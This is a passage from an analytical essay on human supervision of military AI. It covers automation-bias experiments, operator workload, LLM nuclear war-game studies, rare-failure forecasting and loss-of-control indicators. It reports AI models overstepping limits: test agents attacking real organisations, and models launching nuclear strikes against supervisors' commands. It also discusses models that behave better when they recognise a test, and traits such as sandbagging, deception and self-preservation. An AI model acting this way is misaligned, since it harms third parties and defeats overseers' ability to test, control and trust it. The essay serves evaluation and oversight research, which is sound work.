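"Consensual AI" roughly matches a human in the loop, and "monitored AI" a human on the loop. When the automation failed, people who had been working manually gave the highest percentage of correct responses, and those who had been using full automation the lowest. People who knew less about the situation also took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. For example, an officer who has spent the watch choosing which sensor to query knows why the southern sector is thinly covered, but one who has only watched the agent choose may never have thought about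 it.

Later experiments tested which parts of a job are risky to automate. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people did better in normal operation when a machine carried out the actions, but recovered less well when the machine failed.

Single experiments of this kind are small and often give conflicting results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis in which several of them pooled 18 such studies. They call its main result the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but performed worse and knew less about the situation when it failed.

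The meta-analysis measured these links with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. In the experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also proposes or selects an action, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. The −0.90 is weak evidence, because only two of those experiments seem to have measured recovery from a breakdown. Still, the naval agent falls into the riskier category, automation that proposes or selects an action, when it chooses the next sensor, and so does Agent Network when it prepares options for a commander.

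Most of the 18 experiments used students, so they leave open whether trained crews have the same problem. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found no such trade-off. They concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

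Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the program guiding the operators breaks down or gives wrong instructions. In the simulator, that program kept working while a valve in the plant stuck, and a better program should help people deal with a stuck valve. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did fit the model.

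If a frigate's radar fails and the agent reports it, a more capable agent probably helps the officers on watch. But if the agent has mislabelled a ship, the officers need knowledge that they have had little reason to maintain because the agent is competent. The nuclear study supports optimism about the first case but provides little evidence about the second. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question how strong the effect is in real workplaces.

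### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when following it would have helped. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, whereas the *Vincennes* crew overrode correct data.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies on roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then made ten identifications. Part of each aircraft was hidden, and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation and could change their minds.

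The researchers varied three things at random. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and its advice was either right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Most influences on switching were modest. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. Competence at the task mattered more. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

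Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would rise with a little knowledge and fall with a lot. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20% for people with no background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale.

The rise is better supported than the fall. Nobody in the sample scored above 0.86, so the 16% figure, which corresponds to a score of 1, is an extrapolation. At 0.86, the published coefficients give a chance of switching of about 19 or 20%, much the same as for people with no background. The data therefore suggest that people with some knowledge of AI rely on it most, but they cannot show that experts rely on it less than beginners do.

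Switching answers can be the right choice, because half the advice was meant to be right. Among people who had done poorly during practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the advice. When it could make the difference between a right and a wrong answer, the group's accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. A navy could get its officers to switch less often by telling them to ignore the agent, but they would then ignore its correct warnings too.

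### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets' figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), but the two groups' intervals do not overlap.

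Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance for a choice between two options. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this advantage, though five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

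Cadets appeared to reject correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44% of rounds compared with 45%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. However, the figures count everyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. They cover 516 of the cadets' rounds, about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. If so, both groups rejected correct advice much less than 44% of the time, and their rates may have differed.

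The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so they had no chance to make errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Errors of omission may be the more common danger with the naval agent, which decides which contacts to leave out of the picture. Officers cannot question a contact they never see the way they could question a doubtful label.

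### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers in robotics have a simple estimate of how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. The number of robots one person can control is called the fan-out, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed an equation for it and ways to measure its terms. A common version is

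fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for four minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the fan-out is 4/1 + 1 = 5. The supervisor spends a minute on each of five drones and returns to the first just as it needs attention. This schedule leaves no spare time, and it works only if the drones need help in turn.

Suppose instead that the drones need help at random moments, still flying unaided for four minutes on average and then needing an average of one minute of help. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, when a drone needs help, the supervisor is busy with another one 69% of the time. The drone waits about 75 seconds on average, which is longer than the intervention itself. On average, only 3.2 of the five drones are flying properly, instead of four. If an enemy jams all five at once, the last one waits four minutes before the supervisor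 starts on it.

Supervisors also lose time because they do not notice that a machine needs them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) used a simulation of several independent drones to add waiting times to the estimate of how many vehicles one operator can control. The predicted capacity dropped by as much as 67%, mainly because operators had lost awareness of the situation. It still dropped by 36% in a highly automated system that needed a person only for exceptions. If the estimate without waiting times were five drones, these reductions would leave fewer than two in the worst case and about three in the highly automated system.

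*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to contradict this, since it finds that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out. But its simulated robots were surveying an area. A robot waiting for help there loses time but does no damage, so adding another robot can still get more work done. Helping the robots in a better order than first come, first served also greatly increased the rate at which they covered the area. A larger team therefore makes sense when machines can wait safely, but not when each one may be about to do harm.

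In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model of fan-out that they found more accurate than those based on neglect time. For long-running agents, the main difficulty is knowing when neglect time has ended. A supervisor can see on a map that a drone has drifted off course, but may see no sign that an agent has stored a wrong inference.

In swarm exercises, operators can direct many more robots without really increasing fan-out, because they supervise groups rather than individual robots. OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots. Under the fan-out formula, at one minute per intervention, a person could supervise 250 robots individually only if each ran alone for 249 minutes, longer than most small drones can fly. The operators instead gave orders to groups,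 such as to surround a building, and software divided up the work. An operator who directs ten groups has ten things to supervise, however many robots the groups contain, but would probably not notice if one robot went to the wrong door.

### Nine seconds for each approval

A supervisor who approves recommendations faces a similar limit. If agents produce 400 recommendations an hour, one officer has 9 seconds to check each (3,600 seconds / 400). The table shows how many officers would be needed for more careful checks.

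| Time for each check | Checks per officer per hour | Officers needed for 400 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 400 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 180 | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 14 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 67 |

One Israeli officer described spending twenty seconds on each name from Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the system's use to the levels of confidence commanders chose to accept.

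Nine seconds overstates the time an officer has for each recommendation, because recommendations do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes eight seconds, a recommendation waits about 32 seconds on average before the officer looks at it. Cutting the check to six seconds reduces the average wait to six seconds. An officer under pressure to clear the queue can therefore greatly shorten the wait by checking slightly less carefully.

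Accuracy also makes the job harder in how the officer's decisions look to others. Suppose 1% of the 400 recommendations are wrong, and the officer catches three of the four wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the good ones. The officer then rejects about 23 recommendations an hour, 20 of which were sound. A commander who reviews those decisions will see that the officer's objections are usually wrong. A colleague who approves everything will be right 99% of the time, but will let through four errors an hour instead of one.

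Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect approvers to cope with such a workload by bundling many small decisions into one, deferring to the AI, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Bundling doesn't give them more time per recommendation, since an officer who has three minutes to approve a batch of 20 still has only nine seconds for each. Changing the settings is more worrying, because the agent's supervisors would no longer know which decisions it was making alone.

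Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will almost certainly not work in high-intensity war, and that weapons able to decide for themselves are probably inevitable. They base this on argument rather than an experiment, and they assume that people cannot slow the flow of decisions. That may be true of incoming missiles, but it is less true of a planning agent, whose owners can limit how many proposals it sends in an hour. They would lose some speed, and whether an enemy would exploit the delay depends on the operation.

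### Which aids help

An aid for supervisors should help them tell good advice from bad. Some aids only make supervisors agree with the advice more often, which looks like an improvement as long as the advice is good.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, found that the most effective designs get people to question the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of mental effort to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A sentence from the agent such as "classified as merchant because of speed and route" gives the officer a reason to agree, while the raw sonar record lets them check the classification.

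Statements about reliability especially influence trained people. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while comparable members of the public barely reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But advisers described as tested were as likely to be wrong as the others, so the description did not help predict whether the advice was right. Relying on such a description makes sense only if somebody keeps it accurate. If a navy certifies an agent in January and connects it to a new database in March, its officers may be trusting a certification that no longer applies.

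A display of uncertainty for each contact would be more useful than a general label, provided that the stated confidence matched the error rate. These experiments did not test such a display. They used a general low-confidence label, which made cadets switch less often but did not show them which advice to doubt.

Some evidence from industry supports giving operators feedback about the state of the automation. Gawron describes a 1999 analysis of 136 oil refinery incidents, which found that control design was one of the main categories of cause and that lack of feedback was the main problem in that category. An earlier study of factory accidents recommended telling operators in plain words why a machine had stopped. Both studies rely on accident reports, so they show what was missing when things went wrong but not how many accidents better feedback would have prevented.

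The evidence for training is mixed. West Point's results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the cause is its teaching or the kind of people it admits. Another approach is to let trainees experience failures of the automation before they depend on it. Some research suggests this changes how people use automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included it.

Another option is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Everyone in the two aircraft studies did this, which may have protected them from over-reliance. An officer who receives an already marked target has no independent judgement to defend, so over-reliance could be worse than 8% or 18%. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order matters.

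A forced pause is meant to have a similar effect by delaying approval until the person has had time to think. It is feasible only if recommendations arrive slowly enough. At 400 recommendations an hour, a ten-second pause before each one would require 67 minutes of waiting per hour.

### Stress, rank and months of routine

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey and earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total. Their wrong answers harmed no one. Fear could make an officer check more carefully or accept the first plausible answer, and an experiment without danger cannot show which would happen.

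The researchers also did not test the effect of rank. They introduced the adviser as a member of the participant's team, and participants could overrule it without explaining themselves to anyone. A junior officer on a naval watch may not have that freedom. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can also create over-reliance if its standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Individual training would not fix that. They suggest experiments on whole teams, and on sergeants and mid-career officers as well as cadets.

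The effect of months of routine on supervisors probably matters most for long-running systems, and the results of the aircraft experiments are likely too optimistic about it. The advice in those experiments was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more over-reliance errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An agent that is right 99% of the time for three months would give its supervisors far less practice at disagreeing than the participants had.

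Studies of airline pilots give some idea of the effects of long experience with automation. In one simulator study that Gawron describes, 18 pilots reported that 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when a flight went to plan, compared with 7% when it did not. Their attention returned when they knew something was wrong, so this would be little help with an error that nobody had noticed.

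Another study put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots had kept their ability to fly by hand and scan the instruments, but their cognitive skills had suffered more, and they navigated less well with older radio aids than with the flight computer. After six months with an agent, a naval watch team might similarly remember how to plot a contact by hand but struggle to work out which contacts were missing. Switching the agent off would then disrupt the watch more than it would have on the first day of the deployment.

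## Simulated crises and forecasts of rare harmful behaviour

Because researchers cannot stage a real war to test an agent, they have language models play through invented crises, and they use statistics to estimate how often a model will do something harmful that it never did in testing. Most of these war games cast the model as a national leader or a leader's adviser, a far more senior role than the naval agent's. The games are still informative because they show how much a model's choices can change when the question changes only slightly.

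### Eight nations for fourteen days

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first such studies. In each game, copies of one model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran ten games for each combination, or 150 in all.

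GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.13 to 0.21% of its actions, depending on the scenario, or about once per game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions. The timing of escalation was also hard to foresee, because in some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the level of escalation rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern behind these jumps.

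Each action in the simulation received an escalation score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. Each nation's scores were then added up for the day, so many small provocations could outweigh a few attacks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, which makes GPT-4 look twice as dangerous. But GPT-4 committed no violence in that scenario, while Llama-2-Chat averaged six violent actions per game and launched a nuclear strike about once every two or three games. GPT-4 scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions.

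No people played this game. Rivera and colleagues point to other war games in which people tended to be more cautious, but those games had different rules.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared national security experts with language models in the same fictional crisis. They divided 214 experts into 48 teams, which had to respond to a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team made two rounds of decisions, with 21 possible actions in total and no nuclear option. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated such teams in 80 games for each set-up.

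For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, however, the study could have missed moderate differences. Where the models and experts clearly differed, the models were not always more aggressive. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon select targets automatically.

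The effect of instructions is more worrying for anyone who hopes to control an agent through the orders it receives. The briefing listed three presidential priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Adding this list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. The model may have given more weight to protecting service members than to avoiding escalation, but the study does not establish why.

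Simulated teams were also a poor substitute for a real staff. Their discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing the members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A headquarters that tested a plan with such a simulation would hear little of the disagreement that a human staff might raise.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

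*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games that lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but could then act differently.

According to King's College London, where Payne is a professor, tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, and no model chose any of them. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

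GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testers who had tried only open-ended games would have called it cautious, and two of its opponents misjudged it in much the same way. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, a military agent will often work to a deadline, and a test without one could miss important behaviour.

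Some of the most alarming results came from a simulation rule that imitated the confusion of war by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more severe one. Three sides reached all-out nuclear war, but the rule caused two of these cases, both involving GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum critique, questions the rule's design and its influence on the headlines. The rule is a reasonable way to study how an opponent reacts to an accident, but the escalations it causes should not count as evidence of a model's own willingness to start a nuclear war.

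Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, so a model that was behind had little to gain from a concession. Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. No human players faced the same rules and incentives, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

### The same question in other words

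Later studies replaced long games with single decisions repeated many times. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, asked each version five times and collected 380,560 answers. About half the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

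Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had less effect than the country did, adding at most 8 percentage points.

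The models often gave different answers to the same question. When the researchers asked each question five times, shuffling only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who consulted such a model once could not tell that a second request might produce the opposite advice.

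In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that the language of a simulation can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear launch, an effect few testers would have thought to look for. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed nation in the last round of a fictional contest, choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. The opponent could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When the nation was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

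The language the model reasoned in affected its launch rate more than the language of the question did. When Touchent asked the question in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37% of runs. When he told it to reason in English, it launched in 93%, more than twice the rate with no instruction about reasoning language. A navy could easily add such an instruction to make its agent's logs readable, without realising that it affected decisions about force.

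Wording can also restrain a model. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that references to law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands.

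The table shows why the published rates differ so widely.

| Study | Choices | What the rate counts | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 27 actions, up to three a day | Actions | 0 to 0.21%; about 7% without safety training |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 21 actions over two rounds | No nuclear option | None possible |
| Payne | 30 options each turn | Games in which anyone used tactical weapons | 95% |
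| Jensen and colleagues | 5 answers to one question | Answers | Under 2% |
| Touchent | 11 levels in one final round | Final decisions | 0 to 100%, by model, scenario and language |

Payne's study counted nuclear use by game, which accounts for a large part of the difference between its 95% and the benchmark's 2%. An average game contained 31 decisions (two sides, about 16 turns each). If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, 47% of games would include it. The scenarios, the opponents and the rewards for winning could account for the rest of the difference.

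None of these rates can be used to estimate what a model would do in a real crisis. The studies are more useful for identifying conditions that change a model's behaviour, such as a deadline, a list of priorities or an instruction about language, which testers can then vary deliberately. But there is no complete list of these conditions, and few people would have expected Japanese to be one of them before Touchent's experiment.

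### No failures so far

Claude Sonnet launched in none of its 30 Japanese runs when it was already winning, but it might still do so in rare cases. If runs are independent and each has a probability p of a launch, the chance of seeing no launch in n runs is (1−p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the launch rate after n runs without a launch is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 30 runs, the limit is about 10%.

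Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in its 14 appearances in Payne's games, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. By the same rule, that record is compatible with a true rate of about 20%, and perhaps a higher one, since the appearances were not fully independent.

For a long-running agent, each hour of operation can count as a trial. A navy that wants 95% confidence that its agent fails less than once in 10,000 hours needs to test it for about 30,000 hours without a failure, which would take one agent nearly three and a half years. If the agent fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours. Even after 30,000 hours without a failure, the chance of failure in each 30-day deployment could still be as high as 7%. To lower that limit to 1% with the same confidence, the navy would need about 215,000 failure-free hours, or almost 25 years.

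Testers can save time by running many copies at once. A hundred copies would complete 30,000 hours in less than two weeks. However, that calculation treats all hours as interchangeable, and the Patriot clock error grew the longer a battery ran. If 3,750 batteries had each run for eight hours, they would have accumulated 30,000 hours without losing a target to the error, yet all of them would have been at risk of losing targets by the end of a full day. Similarly, a hundred short runs provide little evidence of what an agent's memory will contain in its fourth week. Copies that share a flaw and face the same recorded data also provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials.

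Rare behaviour is harder still to catch. If an agent does something harmful once in a million decisions, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The behaviour has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million uses. It would not appear in 99 out of 100 test programmes of about 10,000 uses each, although it would probably appear in service. If the naval agent makes a judgement every ten minutes, fifty such agents will make a million in less than five months.

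### From a thousand tests to a hundred thousand uses

Testers can get more out of a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers vary. A request that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one in every thousandth attempt. They call this chance the query's "elicitation probability", and forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set:

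1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by asking it many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Plot those scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

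The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods and record temperatures. It predicts that the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few patterns, and Jones and colleagues found that elicitation probabilities often fit one of them. Under that pattern, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

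If the worst query in a hundred has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in a thousand has a 0.1% chance, then −ln p, where p is that chance, falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The forecast is that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
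|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

A tester who asked each of the thousand queries once would probably have seen no failures. According to the forecast, a deployment a hundred times larger than the test is likely to include a query about twenty times as risky as the worst one tested.

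Jones and colleagues tested the method by holding back most of a large set of queries. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

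The researchers also forecast how often a model given different roles would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on questions where no role in the test had made the harmful choice the more likely one. Developers most need forecasts in those cases. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to agents that have tools.

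A tenfold margin of error is wide for a weapon, but a rough warning is much better than a clean test result that reveals nothing. The method's main weakness is its assumption that test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users take a model into new settings or adversaries adapt to it, and they name both as open problems.

Armed forces should expect both. The naval agent's situations in the first week of a war may look nothing like those in its peacetime trials, and a straight line fitted to peacetime data cannot predict them. An enemy would also choose situations deliberately rather than at random. In the example, the worst of 100,000 queries has a 2% chance of causing the behaviour each time. An enemy who discovered that situation and recreated it a hundred times would have an 87% chance of causing the behaviour at least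 once.

Long runs pose another problem because the method treats each query as separate, whereas each step in an agent's trajectory changes the next one. Forecasters could treat a whole 30-day run as a single query, but they would then need hundreds of runs, each repeated many times, to estimate the probabilities. The method is more practical for short, frequent decisions, such as how to label a contact, if the test queries include the kinds of notes that the agent's memory will hold.

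### Warning signs of lost control

A forecast of this kind needs a specific behaviour to look for. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, look for general traits that might precede a loss of control. Their framework borrows from criminology the idea that harm requires motive, ability and weak supervision together. It divides these three factors into 13 aspects:

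- **Misaligned motive:** curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
- **Harm-enabling capability:** autonomy, cyber capability, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- **Monitoring evasion:** situational awareness, sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), deception, persuasion and sabotage.

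The researchers gave 13 models 29 tasks that measured aspects of three factors (motive, capability and evasion) on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged the aspect scores within each factor and multiplied the three averages. A model with averages of 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.11. The models' actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

They then compared the scores with the models' failure rates in 400 simulated cases, where a failure meant that the model reached a harmful goal without a monitoring program detecting it. The correlation across models was strong, at 0.84. It was weaker, at 0.57, for predicting which model would fail in which scenario, so the score accounted for only about a third of that variation. The 0.84 is also imprecise because there were only 13 models, five of them from one family. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from 0.54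 to 0.95.

Huang and colleagues call this "prospective predictive validity", but they did not check the scores against anything the models later did in ordinary use. They built each of the 20 scenarios by combining one aspect from each factor, so the scenarios tested the same traits that the tasks had measured. Some scenarios also told the model to pursue the harmful goal, so a failure there may reflect obedience as much as the model's own motives. The result is good evidence that short, simple tests can predict performance in longer and more elaborate ones. It is still unknown whether they can predict a loss of control in the field. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on simulations because waiting for a real loss of control would be too dangerous.

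The formula has limitations that matter for military use. Because it multiplies the factors, a system with no misaligned motive scores zero however much damage it can do, as the Patriot battery at Dhahran would have. Averaging can also hide a single severe problem. For example, a model that scored 0.9 for sabotage and 0.1 for each of the other four kinds of evasion would get a moderate 0.26 for the whole factor. Because the score is not a rate, a commander cannot use it to estimate how many hours an agent is likely to run before something goes wrong.

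An indicator of one kind of harm may be a poor guide to another. GPT-5.2 had a comparatively low score and low failure rates in this framework, yet it launched nuclear weapons in at least 93% of runs in each of Touchent's scenarios and languages. These findings are compatible because Touchent's instructions said that the nation's leadership expected to win, and launching was a way of following them. A navy therefore also has to foresee harm from an agent that follows its instructions.

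Indicators may be more useful for finding what to fix. When Huang and colleagues retrained one model on the motives for which it had scored worst, its failure rate in the simulated cases fell from 32% to 25%. Retraining it on all five motives reduced the rate by the same amount but harmed its general abilities more.

### What models say and what they do

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of its test agents had acted against real people and organisations. The agents were taking a routine cybersecurity test with internet access and some safety filters switched off (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found unsanctioned behaviour in 19, or 16% (Lagonsin, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue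 actions*, 2026). The behaviour was far from rare in these tests, but the conditions were deliberately permissive.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. That kind of explanation comes after the event, so a commander who wants a warning beforehand might ask an agent what it would do.

The nuclear games suggest that the answer could be a poor guide. Payne found that Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At the higher levels, which involved nuclear weapons, 60 to 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. The announcements were meant for an opponent, so bluffing was part of the game, but Claude's private notes were not a reliable guide either. In one game it wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and in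 the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

This weakens any forecast that relies on a model's answers about how it would act. If a commander questioned an agent about the rules for protecting civilians, excellent answers would show that the model can recognise a violation, but not that it will apply that knowledge while carrying out a task. Several tasks in Huang and colleagues' framework and all those in the nuclear benchmark are multiple-choice questions, so they have the same limitation. Evidence from complete trajectories, in which the agent has tools and a goal, takes longer to collect but is closer to the behaviour in question.

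Even complete trajectories can mislead if the model recognises a test. A model that behaves well for that reason might behave worse in service.

A model that recognises tests could attack much less often in them than in real operations. Suppose a model says it is being tested in 60 of 100 test runs and attacks in none of those, but attacks in two of the other 40. Its attack rate is 2% across all the runs and 5% across those 40. If the model would hardly ever mistake a real operation for a test, 5% is the better estimate. Even that figure is uncertain, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, and the 40 runs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

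Huang and colleagues found some reason for optimism. The models they tested scored 0.71 on average for situational awareness but only 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage, so most models that could recognise monitoring did little to exploit it. An agent might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise and take risks that it would otherwise avoid. Several models refused to discuss a nuclear strike when Touchent asked them directly, but took part once he presented the decision as a move in a game.

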